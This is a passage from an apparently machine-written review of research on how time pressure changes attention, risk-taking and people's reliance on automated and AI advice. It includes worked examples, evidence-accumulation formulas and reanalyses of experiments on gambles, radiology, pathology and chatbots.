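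This explanation can become circular. If researchers call information important because hurried people keep it, no result could count against the explanation. They need a separate measure of importance, such as the time people spend on each item when unhurried. By that measure, Ben Zur and Breznitz's experiment counts against the explanation, because people preferred to look at possible wins when they had 32 seconds but turned to possible losses when they had 8.

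Where people look when they aren't hurried may be a poor measure of what matters to them, because they have time to look at everything. In *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, participants had 1.5 or 10 seconds to accept or reject a division of money between themselves and a partner. Where they looked early on when they had 10 seconds did not predict how their gaze would change under time pressure. The researchers used a model that accounted for each person's eye movements to estimate how much they cared about their own payoff and their partner's. These estimates did predict where people looked early on and how this changed under pressure.

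People also differed more from one another when they had to hurry, as one would expect if each person looked first at what mattered most to them. When the researchers made participants look at the partner's payoff instead of their own, they became more generous, but only under time pressure. Where a hurried person looks early on can therefore affect the choice as well as reflect what the person cares about. However, the payoffs in this experiment were certain, so it can't show whether a possible loss would attract more attention than an equally important possible gain.

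#### An example that separates the two explanations

Suppose 40 doctors have to decide whether to give the clot-dissolving drug. A screen has one closed box about the chance of recovery and another about the risk of bleeding. A week earlier, 30 of the doctors said bleeding mattered more to them and 10 said recovery did. The table shows the share of viewing time they might spend on the bleeding box, first without a time limit and then with a ten-second limit.

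| | No limit | Ten seconds, if hurry favours bad news | Ten seconds, if hurry favours what matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 doctors who put bleeding first | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 doctors who put recovery first | 40% | 55% | 25% |
| Average of all 40 | 55% | 70% | 62.5% |

The average rises under both explanations, so a researcher who looked only at the average might conclude that hurry turns attention to bad news, even if a quarter of the doctors had shifted the opposite way. The 30 doctors who put bleeding first can't help decide between the explanations, and adding more doctors like them wouldn't change that. A good test needs enough people who care most about the possible gain, and researchers have to identify them before the timed task begins.

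The test is harder still because a box about a benefit can contain bad news. If the recovery box says that the drug hardly ever works, a doctor who lingers over it is attending to bad news. Hair and Bond (2018) found in four experiments that people process negative information more extensively than positive information only on the attributes they consider most important. On other attributes, the difference shrank or reversed. If this also holds under time pressure, each explanation is partly right, because importance determines which box a doctor opens and bad news inside it gets extra attention. An experiment that counted every look at the recovery box as attention to good news would not detect the extra attention to bad news.

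#### Where hurried people look first

Recent eye-tracking experiments give little support to the idea that hurry makes people look first at losses. In *Time to Pay Attention?*, 40 participants received some points and chose between gambling with them and accepting a sure outcome equal to the gamble's average value. The researchers described the sure outcome either as points kept or as points lost. For example, a person who starts with 60 points and keeps 18 has lost 42.

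A one-second limit made participants look first at the sure option more often when it was a gain, 68% of the time compared with 58% without a limit. When the sure option was a loss, they looked at it first only about 40% of the time, with or without the limit.

The display may explain part of the result. The researchers drew the options as pie charts, with gains and losses in different shades of grey, which let people spot a sure gain in their peripheral vision. Most of the gambles had a low chance of winning, so their charts looked much like the chart for a sure loss. Participants may not have been able to tell a gamble from a sure loss quickly enough to choose where to look first.

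*How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* describes a similar experiment with 26 students. Hurry again made people more likely to look first at sure gains (50% of the time, up from 34%), but made no significant difference for losses. Over the whole decision, the certain option's share of viewing time rose from 41% to 55%. The researchers combined gains and losses for this comparison, so it suggests that hurried people prefer to look at certain outcomes, which are quick to understand, but doesn't show whether they prefer to look at good or bad ones.

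### When it pays to focus on losses

Suppose that of 100 similar stroke patients, 30 would recover without a drug and 45 would recover with it, but the drug would cause serious bleeding in 5. A doctor who reads only about the bleeding may withhold the drug, which would prevent 5 serious bleeds but also 15 recoveries. That is right only if a serious bleed is more than three times as bad as a missed recovery.

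Now suppose the scan shows a patch that may be blood. Among 100 patients with such a scan, the drug might cause serious bleeding in 30 and help only 5 more recover. Withholding the drug is right unless a missed recovery is more than six times as bad as a serious bleed. A doctor who checks for bleeding first will probably make the right decision, even with no time to read anything else.

It makes sense to check first for a loss that would be severe and hard to undo, especially if avoiding it means giving up little. But this focus on losses becomes harmful when even a small risk of bleeding is enough to rule out a drug. A patient who doesn't get the drug may miss a recovery, which is also a loss, but withholding it can look safe because nobody lists missed recoveries as a side effect.

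The four claims about hurried people also have different practical consequences. A police officer who looks longer at a suspect's hands has a better chance of noticing that the dark object in them is a phone. An officer who looks no longer than usual but thinks a gun is more likely may shoot an unarmed person.

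## Whether hurry makes people take more risks

People under time pressure might take more risks because they overlook dangers, or fewer because they look for a safe way out. Researchers have mostly tested this with gambles for small sums, since they can set the amounts and chances exactly. A sure $50 and a 50% chance of $100 are both worth $50 on average, so someone who prefers the sure $50 is risk averse and someone who prefers the gamble is risk seeking.

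A meta-analysis by Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024), summarised by Consumer Researcher, covers four decades of results, with 213 effects from 83 papers and 65,574 people. Time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5% of the effects (about 82) and reduced it in 61.5% (about 131). If time pressure made no difference and the effects were independent, such an uneven split would be very unlikely. But many papers contribute several effects, which may share the same flaws, and counting only the direction of each effect gives a tiny effect as much weight as a large one.

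### Conditions that change the effect

Belli and colleagues tested whether four groups of conditions could explain why the results conflict. One group concerns the time limit. Time pressure led to more risk-taking when the limit was absolute, such as seven seconds for everybody, than when it was relative, meaning based on each person's own practice times. It also led to more risk-taking when the limit was objective, such as a stated number of seconds, than when it was ambiguous, such as an instruction to be quick.

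Other findings concern how noticeable the bad outcome is. A doctor can learn a drug's risk from a description, such as reading that it causes bleeding in 5% of patients, or from experience, such as giving it to twenty patients and seeing one of them bleed. Hurried people took fewer risks when they learned from a description and when researchers presented the outcomes as losses instead of gains.

The severity of the bad outcome matters too. Time pressure made people more cautious when they chose between two gambles and had to accept the result than when they only said how willing they were to take risks and had nothing to lose. The last group concerns how vulnerable people are to the outcome. A loss of $1,000, for example, is much harder on someone with no savings than on someone with plenty.

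These are mostly comparisons between studies, and the conditions were not randomly assigned, so experiments with losses may also have used shorter time limits or different participants. Belli and colleagues controlled for differences in method, but only for those they had recorded.

### Gains, losses and the comparison group

Individual experiments disagree even about how time pressure affects choices involving gains and losses. In *Tempus fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann found that time pressure had no effect on choices between gains but made people take fewer risks with losses. When Wegier and Spaniol described gambles to students, time pressure also reduced risk-taking with losses, lowering the share of risky choices from 38% to 32%. With gains the share rose from 34% to 40%, but the rise was not quite significant.

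Saqib and Chan argue that hurry reverses people's usual attitudes, making them risk seeking with gains and risk averse with losses. In their account, hurried people expect the most extreme outcome and measure the others against it. A sure $50 then feels like a loss to someone who expects to win $100, and losing $50 feels like a gain to someone who expects to lose $100.

*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) found that hurry made people take fewer risks with gains and more with losses. In four experiments, about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria chose between a sure amount and a 50% chance of a larger one, for real money. Some had at most 7 seconds to answer, while others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering. With gains, the hurried group gambled in 60.8% of choices and the waiting group in 67.3%. With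 losses, the hurried group gambled in 53.3% of choices and the waiting group in 45.6%. The researchers had expected this, on the theory that quick, intuitive thinking exaggerates people's usual tendency to play safe with gains and gamble with losses.

The findings conflict partly because the researchers compared hurry with different things. The two experiments in *Tempus fugit* compared a four-second limit with no limit, while most of those by Kirchler and colleagues compared a seven-second limit with a forced wait. Only their second Austrian experiment, with 606 students, also had a group that could answer whenever it liked. The table shows how often each group gambled.

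| | Seven-second limit | No limit | Forced 20-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 59.5% | 64.1% | 59.4% |
| Losses | 45.3% | 45.4% | 39.5% |

With losses, the time limit had no effect, and the wait made students more cautious. A researcher who compared only the hurried and waiting groups could therefore report that hurry increases risk-taking, when the difference came from the wait. With gains, the hurried and waiting groups gambled equally often, and both gambled less than the group with no limit, although the difference was only weakly significant for the hurried group.

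The studies conflict less when time pressure is compared with having no time limit. Time pressure made people more cautious with losses in *Tempus fugit* and in Wegier and Spaniol's experiment, but made no difference to the Austrian students. The four-second limit in *Tempus fugit* was tighter than the Austrian students' limit, which could explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because Wegier and Spaniol used a loose limit, set so that each student would have met it in three-quarters of the practice choices.

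Results also conflict for gambles that can bring either a gain or a loss. *Tempus fugit* found that hurry increased loss aversion in some of the choices. Kirchler and colleagues offered students an even chance of winning €8 or losing between €2 and €10, and found no significant difference. Hurried students accepted 51.5% of these gambles, those who waited accepted 49.3%, and those with no time limit accepted 48.6%.

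### Learning the chances from experience

Wegier and Spaniol also ran a version in which 49 students had to discover the chances for themselves. The students pressed a button to draw sample outcomes from a risky option as many times as they liked, then chose between that option and a sure amount. Those with a time limit drew an average of 8.6 samples, compared with 12.9 for those without one.

People who draw fewer samples are more likely to miss a rare outcome. Someone who draws 9 times has a 39% chance of never seeing an outcome that comes up one time in ten, compared with 25% for someone who draws 13 times. If the rare outcome is a large loss, the hurried person may gamble more because they don't know about it.

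In this experiment, though, time pressure had no overall effect on risk-taking with either gains or losses. Hurried students did choose the risky option more often when it had a 90% chance of turning out well (72% against 56%). The difference remained when the researchers took the number of samples into account, so missed outcomes probably don't explain it. Each group had about 25 students, so a modest overall effect could easily have gone undetected.

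### When mistakes look like a taste for risk

All these experiments count choices. A change in the count may reflect a change in risk preference, a person's stable liking for or dislike of uncertain outcomes. It may also reflect hurried people choosing less consistently, so that they less reliably pick the option they prefer.

*Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking* (Olschewski and Rieskamp, 2021) shows how hard these effects are to tell apart. In the first experiment, 43 people chose between pairs of gambles, with a limit of 30 seconds for half of the choices and 2 seconds for the other half. They took the riskier gamble 36% of the time with the 30-second limit and 40% of the time with the 2-second limit.

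These people may have come to like risk more, or they may equally have picked at random in some of the hurried choices. A random pick would be the riskier gamble half the time, so guessing in about 29% of the hurried choices would be enough to raise the share of riskier picks from 36% to 40%.

Guessing has the opposite effect on people who usually gamble. In the experiments by Kirchler and colleagues, random picks in about 38% of choices would be enough to explain why the share for gains fell from 67.3% to 60.8%. But guessing alone can't explain their results for losses, because it moves a share toward 50% and never past it, and the share for losses rose from 45.6% to 53.3%. In the American experiment, the share for losses moved further from 50%, rising from 54.0% to 62.8%.

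A similar problem affects research on intelligence and risk. In *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022) point out that most risk-taking tasks misclassify random choices as risk seeking. They compared two explanations across many studies, one based on risk preferences and the other on decision errors, and favored decision errors.

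### Deciding on less evidence

One possible explanation for why hurry would make people less consistent comes from the evidence accumulation models described earlier, in which a hurried person settles for a lower threshold. With a gamble, the person thinks of one consequence after another, such as the pleasure of winning or the regret of losing. Each thought moves a running total up, toward taking the gamble, or down, toward refusing it. The person takes the gamble if the total reaches the threshold at plus *a* first, and refuses it if the total reaches minus *a* first.

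The drift, *v*, is the average speed at which the total moves toward the option the person favours. The noise, *s*, is the size of the random movements around that average. If the total starts at zero, halfway between the thresholds, then:

chance of the favoured choice = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²))

mean time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*/*s*²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as the number in brackets grows. With *v* and *s* both equal to 1, a person with thresholds at plus and minus 1 makes the favoured choice 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. If the person lowers *a* to 0.5 because of a deadline, the mean time falls to 0.23, and the person makes the favoured choice only 73% of the time, because a short run of misleading thoughts can now reach a threshold before better ones correct it.

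Suppose the person likes one gamble and dislikes another equally strongly. The table compares a lower threshold with a real change in risk preference, which adds 0.3 to the drift toward gambling in both cases.

| | Attractive gamble taken | Unattractive gamble taken |
|---|---|---|
| No hurry | 88% | 12% |
| Lower threshold | 73% | 27% |
| Greater liking for risk | 93% | 20% |

A person who comes to like risk more takes both gambles more often, whereas a person who lowers the threshold takes the unattractive gamble more often and the attractive one less often. The effect of a lower threshold on total risk-taking therefore depends on which gambles the researcher offers. If three out of four are unattractive, risk-taking rises from 31% to 38%. If three out of four are attractive, it falls from 69% to 62%. These changes are about as large as many of those in the experiments, even though the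 person's preferences have stayed the same.

If hurried people did the same thinking twice as fast instead of lowering the threshold, *v* and *s*² would both double. The mean time would halve to 0.38, but they would still make the favoured choice 88% of the time. So if hurry changes people's choices, a uniform increase in speed can't be the whole explanation.

A simplified game of blackjack produced the crossing pattern expected from a lower threshold. In each hand, 32 students saw two of their own cards and one of the computer's, then decided whether to take another card. They lost if their total went over 21. When asked to answer as quickly as possible, they took a card less often at low totals, where it was fairly safe, and more often at high totals, where it was dangerous.

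When hurried, the students took fewer cards at low totals and more at high totals. A simple increase or decrease in their liking for risk would not produce these opposite changes, although Olschewski and Rieskamp criticise the analysis for not including a change in risk preference as an alternative within the model. The students also do not seem to have guessed at random on some hands. Guesses should be quick, but hurried students were slow to make unlikely choices, such as refusing a card when there was little danger.

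A lower threshold can also move choices away from 50%. The formulas assume that people begin without a leaning, but a cautious person might start at −0.2. Suppose the gamble is evenly balanced, so the drift is zero. The person takes it 40% of the time with thresholds at plus and minus 1, but only 30% with thresholds at plus and minus 0.5. Their first inclination counts for more because they need less evidence to confirm it. So even if a change is too large or in the wrong direction to be explained by guessing, like the one with losses in the American experiment, it is weak evidence that hurry changed how people value risk.

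### Separating preference, consistency and rule

Olschewski and Rieskamp estimated risk preference and consistency together. They gave each gamble a utility, a number for how much a person values it:

utility = average payoff + *β* × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the payoffs spread around their average, and *β* measures risk preference. A 50% chance of $20 has an average of $10 and a standard deviation of $10. A risk-averse person with a *β* of −0.4 values it at 10 − 4, or $6.

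In the model, the chance of choosing an option depends on the difference in utility divided by a second number, *θ*, which is larger for less consistent people. If the alternative is a sure $8, the person in the example should refuse the gamble. They take it by mistake 16% of the time with a *θ* of 2 and 31% of the time with a *θ* of 4, although *β* is the same.

In the first experiment, *θ* rose from 0.15 to 0.32 under time pressure, while *β* did not change reliably. In a second experiment, 60 students had a time limit averaging about four seconds, which they had met in only a quarter of their practice choices. Risky choices rose from 34% to 38%. *θ* again rose, from 0.26 to 0.36, and *β* did not change reliably.

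The second experiment also included pairs in which one gamble was better whatever a person's attitude to risk. Hurried students chose the worse gamble more often, both when it was the riskier one (9.7% of the time, up from 3.3%) and when it was the safer one (22.5%, up from 16.8%). These errors are good evidence that hurried students chose less consistently, because identifying them doesn't depend on the formula for utility.

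People may also have switched to simpler rules. In the first experiment, the estimated share who compared single outcomes instead of weighing everything rose from 4% to 23%. In the second, it rose from 21% to 38%, but that increase was uncertain. The most common of these rules starts by comparing the gambles' worst outcomes, which usually favours the safer gamble. A switch to that rule would have reduced risky choices, so it can't explain why they increased. Choices also became less consistent among people who still weighed everything.

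The evidence that preferences stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that consistency fell. In the first experiment, the plausible range includes a change in *β* of up to about 0.18, nearly half the size of the average value, −0.39. The second experiment narrows the range somewhat.

Kirchler and colleagues also estimated noise separately, and did find a difference between the hurried and waiting groups' preferences. By their estimates, hurried people valued a 50% chance of winning $10 at about $4.58, and waiting people valued it at $4.72. Hurried people treated a 50% chance of losing $10 as equivalent to a sure loss of $4.06, and waiting people treated it as equivalent to a sure loss of $4.42. Both groups were therefore willing to gamble to avoid a sure loss, and the hurried group was more willing.

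But in the Austrian experiment that included a group with no time limit, the estimated risk preference for losses was the same with a seven-second limit as without one. For gains, the difference was not quite significant. So neither this experiment nor those by Olschewski and Rieskamp clearly shows that a deadline alone changes risk preference. A forced wait may change it, at least for losses.

### People who miss the deadline

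In an experiment with a tight deadline, some people don't answer in time. If researchers leave them out, the hurried group includes only people who can decide quickly, while the comparison group still includes everyone.

Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018), in *Risk, Time Pressure, and Selection Effects*, measured how much this matters. They had 379 people in Munich make two sets of 24 choices between gambles, one under time pressure and one with ample time. Each set was split into two blocks of 12 with a single time limit per block, so people had to divide the time among the choices themselves. If the researchers drew an unanswered choice for payment, the person received the worst possible outcome. Even so, 90 people ran out of time at least once.

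Even when they had plenty of time, the people who ran out of it under pressure were slower, taking 324 seconds over the 24 choices compared with 221 for the others. Their choices also had a higher average payoff, and they were less attracted by the prospect of a gain. For example, in one choice, the first option lost either €4 or €8, with an average loss of €4.60, and the second offered a 15% chance of winning €3 but had an average loss of €5.50. In choices like this, the slower people took the option with the possible gain 47% of the time, compared with 61% for the others.

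People who met the deadline chose the possible gain 60.8% of the time under time pressure, almost the same as the 60.7% they chose with ample time. The whole group, including slower people, chose it 57.4% of the time with ample time. Leaving the slower people out of only the time-pressure results would therefore have made hurry appear to make people keener on gains.

Researchers can avoid this problem by setting a looser limit, but then people may hardly feel any pressure. Kocher and colleagues checked 15 studies of hurry and risk for both faults. They judged that six might suffer from selection and that six applied only weak time pressure. Only one study was clearly free of both. Like Kirchler and colleagues, it found that people in a hurry took less risk with gains and more with losses.

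The six studies with possible selection problems include *Tempus fugit* and the experiments by Kirchler and colleagues. But in Kirchler's experiments, hurried people left only 2.5% to 6.2% of the questions unanswered, and the researchers kept everyone who had answered at least one question of a given type. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain much of their result.

### Predicting what happens in a new situation

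The safest prediction for an untested situation is that hurry will make people's choices less consistent. This effect appears with different gambles, time limits and comparison groups, and in choices where one option is plainly worse. Predicting whether people will take more risks or fewer requires knowing how they choose without hurry and how many of the available risks are worth taking.

People who cope badly with deadlines may avoid jobs that are full of them, so results from students in a laboratory may not apply to traders or emergency doctors. It's hard to correct for this by testing people in advance. In the study by Kocher and colleagues, reasoning ability, mental speed, confidence in coping and several other measures together explained at most 14% of the differences in how well people chose under pressure.

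Most of the gambles were also for small amounts of money. *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* compares choices that arouse strong feelings with those that arouse weaker ones. People's risk aversion differed between the two, and time pressure slightly reduced the difference. This gives no reason to think that hurry affects risk-taking more when feelings are strong, but it doesn't show how people behave when a patient might die.

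Suppose a doctor decides whether to give the clot-dissolving drug to 100 stroke patients, 80 of whom should have it. If the doctor decides as the accumulation model predicts, about 73 patients get the drug when there is no hurry and about 64 when there is. The hurried doctor looks more cautious, but gives the drug to about 5 patients who should not have it, up from 2, and fails to give it to about 22 who need it, up from about 10. If the hospital noticed only the lower total and urged the doctor to be bolder, more of those 22 would get the drug, but so would more of the patients it could harm.

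## How hurried people use advice from a machine

People in a hurry might follow a machine's advice more because they have no time to work out an answer themselves. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, using a simulated drone task in which people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the time people had. Hurried people depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not.

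A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), gives more detail on the earlier work. With enough time, people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow its advice and did as well as the aid or better. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find, presumably because people can find easy targets quickly without help and so gain less by following an aid.

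*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) attributes the extra reliance to rushed thinking, which leaves people to decide by intuition whether to trust the aid. On this account, hurried people follow both good and bad advice. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could be used to stop people from ignoring reliable automation, but this would be risky because the same pressure does harm if the aid becomes less reliable.

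### Why following more can be right

Suppose a program reads 80 out of 100 scans correctly. A radiologist reads 90 correctly with enough time but only 70 in a hurry. Each scan either shows a bleed or doesn't, and the radiologist and the program make their errors independently. The table shows what happens when they disagree.

| | Enough time | In a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Scans on which they disagree | 26 | 38 |
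| Radiologist is right | 18 | 14 |
| Program is right | 8 | 24 |

A radiologist who has enough time should usually overrule the program. One who is in a hurry and can't tell which of them is right should side with the program every time. Doing so raises the number of correct reports from 70 to 80, but it also produces 14 cases of overreliance. Refusing the advice every time would instead produce 24 cases of underreliance.

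The conclusion holds even if some scans are hard for both the radiologist and the program, because on a yes-or-no question, whichever is more accurate overall must be right in more of their disagreements. A radiologist who can recognise the program's typical mistakes can do better still, but recognising them may take time.

A rise in overreliance doesn't by itself show that hurried people are using advice badly. Researchers also need to know how often people follow good advice and how well they would have done without any advice.

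### A chatbot with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured all of these in an experiment in which 485 people answered seven questions with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

On six of the questions, people could consult a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and everyone had to answer the remaining question alone. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. About half the participants had 30 seconds per question, and the rest had no time limit.

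| | No limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Consulted the chatbot when they could | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice after consulting | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after consulting | 74.6% | 72.3% |

Shaw and Nave had predicted that time pressure would increase reliance on the chatbot, but they found no increase in overreliance. Hurried people consulted the chatbot slightly less and followed its wrong answers about as often as other people did. In their discussion, Shaw and Nave still describe time pressure as shifting people toward either intuition or AI, though neither result shows a shift toward AI.

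Hurried people followed correct advice less often, perhaps because some ran out of time. They had 30 seconds to type a question, read the reply and enter an answer. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that they trusted the advice less. The time limit's effect on following correct advice also did not differ significantly from its effect on following wrong advice.

Missing answers could also make overreliance look lower than it was. The researchers scored them as wrong, and may also have counted them as not following the advice. If one in ten consultations on wrong-advice questions ended without an answer, the 72.3% who followed wrong advice would be about 80% of those who answered, higher than the 74.6% among people with no time limit.

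People did not give a first answer before consulting the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how many of them gave up a correct one. But about 67% of hurried people got the question wrong on their own, compared with 53% of the others. Hurried people therefore had fewer correct answers for bad advice to change.

### How often the machine has to be right

Shaw and Nave report separate results for 315 frequent users, who consulted the chatbot at least twice. Under the time limit, they answered 71.3% of questions correctly when the chatbot was set to give right advice and 12.1% when it was set to give wrong advice. Without the limit, the figures were 80.0% and 20.4%.

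These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be before people do better with it than without it. If it is right on a share *p* of questions, then:

accuracy of frequent users = *p* × accuracy with right advice + (1 − *p*) × accuracy with wrong advice

At the break-even point, this equals the accuracy of people answering alone, so:

*p* = (accuracy alone − accuracy with wrong advice) ÷ (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice)

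With the limit, *p* = (32.6 − 12.1) ÷ (71.3 − 12.1), or about 35%.

Without the limit, *p* = (46.9 − 20.4) ÷ (80.0 − 20.4), or about 44%.

The next table applies the same formula to chatbots of different quality.

| Chatbot is right | Frequent users with the limit (32.6% alone) | Frequent users without it (46.9% alone) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 29.9% | 38.3% |
| 40% of the time | 35.8% | 44.2% |
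| 50% of the time | 41.7% | 50.2% |
| 90% of the time | 65.4% | 74.0% |

By this estimate, a chatbot that is right 40% of the time would help people in a hurry but harm people with plenty of time.

The calculation is only illustrative, because frequent users chose to consult the chatbot, while the figures for answering alone come from everyone. The break-even point for hurried frequent users would be 22% if they would have scored 25% alone, and 47% if they would have scored 40%. The figures for answering alone are also imprecise, because each person answered only one question that way. That imprecision by itself means the break-even point could be anywhere from 24% to 45% with the time limit and from 34% to 55% without it.

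Comparing all participants avoids the problem of self-selection. When the chatbot was available and right about half the time, hurried people answered 38.9% of questions correctly, compared with 32.6% alone. People with no time limit answered 51.9% correctly with the chatbot available and 46.9% alone. The gains of 6.3 and 5.0 percentage points are similar, so there is little evidence that the chatbot helped hurried people more.

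With a very accurate chatbot, underreliance becomes the bigger problem. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, a hurried person who copied every answer would score 90%, but frequent users would score only 65.4%, according to the table. Most of that gap would come from questions where they didn't consult the chatbot, rejected a right answer or ran out of time.

### When good advice replaces useful work

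Even a reliable machine can leave people worse off if it replaces work that would have taught them something. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine being on a city council. In the scenario, a company that had polluted the water offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness, then wrote an essay explaining whether to accept the offer.

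Some participants had 10 minutes and others had 30. In pilot studies, people with no time limit took about 20 minutes on average. Some participants could use a GPT-4o chatbot that had all the documents. The researchers found no case in their tests where it misrepresented the documents.

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout scored an average of 3.49 on their essays, compared with 2.75 for people without it. With 30 minutes, people without the chatbot tended to write better essays. They also remembered more of what the documents said. The extra time greatly improved the essays of people without the chatbot, but made only a modest difference for people who had it from the start.

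The score was based mainly on valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about whether a source was trustworthy. A chatbot with all the documents can supply many of these at once, which helps someone who has no time to read everything. The experiment therefore shows that hurried people can produce a better essay by relying on a machine, but not that they understand the decision better.

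### Experts who moved toward the program

When advice is a number, people can follow it partway. Rosbach and colleagues had pathology experts estimate tumor cell percentages with help from a program. The ten-second countdown raised the experts' average reliance on the program from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 would mean adopting its estimates fully. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports almost the same figures, 0.49 and 0.55, but they apparently come from the same experiment and so aren't separate evidence.

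The program was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. The experts' average error was still 1.8 percentage points lower with the program than without it when they had no countdown, and 3.1 points lower when they had one. The difference between these gains was not significant, but hurried experts clearly still benefited from the program despite relying on it more.

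Wrong advice led experts to give up a correct judgement in 38 cases, about 7% of the total, 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak. The difference between the groups was 8.4 points, but the errors varied widely and each group had only 19 cases, so the standard error is about 6 even if the cases are treated as independent. A difference that size could easily be due to chance.

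The rise in reliance is statistically significant, but it could partly reflect greater inconsistency between the experts' first and final estimates. Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, ignores the program's estimate of 60%, and then gives either 36% or 44%. The formula gives an average reliance of 0.17, although the program had no influence. If hurry doubles the expert's inconsistency, so that the second estimate is 32% or 48%, the average rises to 0.31.

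In a separate analysis, the estimated weight the experts gave to the program rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, while the weight they gave to their own earlier estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This fits greater reliance on the program, but hurried first estimates may also be less consistent. If so, they would predict the final ones less well, and the program's estimates could seem to matter more.

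The researchers sorted experts into four bands, from less than 5 years of experience to more than 15. Reliance on the program fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, the same amount by which it rose with the countdown. More experienced experts can probably form a reasonable estimate in ten seconds, so they need the program less.

### Which part of the decision is rushed

A person who gets advice has to look at the problem and then decide what to do with the advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) limited the time for each step separately. Participants did spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks, giving a first answer alone and a final answer after seeing an AI suggestion.

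Limiting the time for the first answer had different effects in the two tasks, but people were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had more time to consider it. Participants also tended to keep their first answers, which takes less time than finding a reason to change them.

This result seems to contradict the finding by Rice and colleagues that hurry increases reliance, but hurried people in both experiments may have done whatever was easiest. It is easiest to keep an answer one has already given, and someone who hasn't formed a view may find it easiest to accept the machine's answer.

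The same deadline could lead people to rely too little or too much on a program's advice, depending on when they see it. If a radiologist with five minutes for a scan spends four and a half of them reading the images, they have little time to reconsider when the program disagrees. If they look at the program's diagnosis after ten seconds, they may never form their own opinion.

Experiments with a single time limit can't separate these effects. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that time pressure marginally increased overreliance among people who saw the advice after giving a first answer. The paper notes that this result probably depended on how much pressure people felt in each part of the decision, but the study did not test the parts separately.

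### Telling good advice from bad

Time pressure can also make people worse at choosing which advice to follow, without changing how much they follow overall. Suppose a doctor follows 80 of 100 good suggestions and 20 of 100 bad ones, but in a hurry follows 60 of the good ones and 40 of the bad. The doctor follows 100 suggestions either way, but overreliance (following bad advice) and underreliance (rejecting good advice) have both doubled.

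Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that time pressure changed how people used an AI's advice. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers gave a first answer, saw an AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. A correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus, for some reviews no matter how long the worker took and for others only if the worker answered within 30 seconds.

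Some workers also saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written for the AI's verdict. The time limit made them less likely to correct a wrong answer when the AI was right, and less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. Both changes were statistically significant. The explanations may have made the task harder, since ChatGPT could write a plausible one for either verdict.

The results fit better with hurried workers becoming less able to tell good advice from bad than with the researchers' explanation, which is that they relied more on the AI. One worker did report relying on it more. But greater reliance should have led people to accept more good advice as well as more bad advice, and they accepted less of the good.

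The time limit also made workers hurry more than they needed to. They took about 20 seconds per review with the limit and 30 seconds without it, but their usual pace would have met the deadline on average. When Haduong and Smith instead threatened to deduct 80 cents for each wrong answer, people took longer, but those with ChatGPT's explanations still became less likely to resist bad advice. Feeling under pressure may therefore be harmful even when people don't rush.

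How far these results apply to skilled work is uncertain. People are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so the workers knew little that could help them check the AI. Each person also judged only eight reviews under each kind of pressure, and only about two of those tested whether the person would correct a wrong answer.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an automated recommendation. They were less accurate with 12 seconds per decision than with 25. Giving them more information about the recommendation improved their accuracy but did not remove the effect of time pressure. People need time to read the extra information before it can help them spot a mistake.

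People can become better at rejecting bad advice when they have an incentive to check it and get feedback on their answers. In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, without a time limit, participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people without pay or feedback. The researchers did not test whether pay and feedback also help under a deadline.

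### Feeling less responsible

Hurried people might also follow a machine because they feel less responsible for the result. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 military cadets and officers to play drone operators deciding whether to attack. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the morally difficult ones, attacking could harm civilians and holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds to decide, and received AI advice for only some of the decisions.

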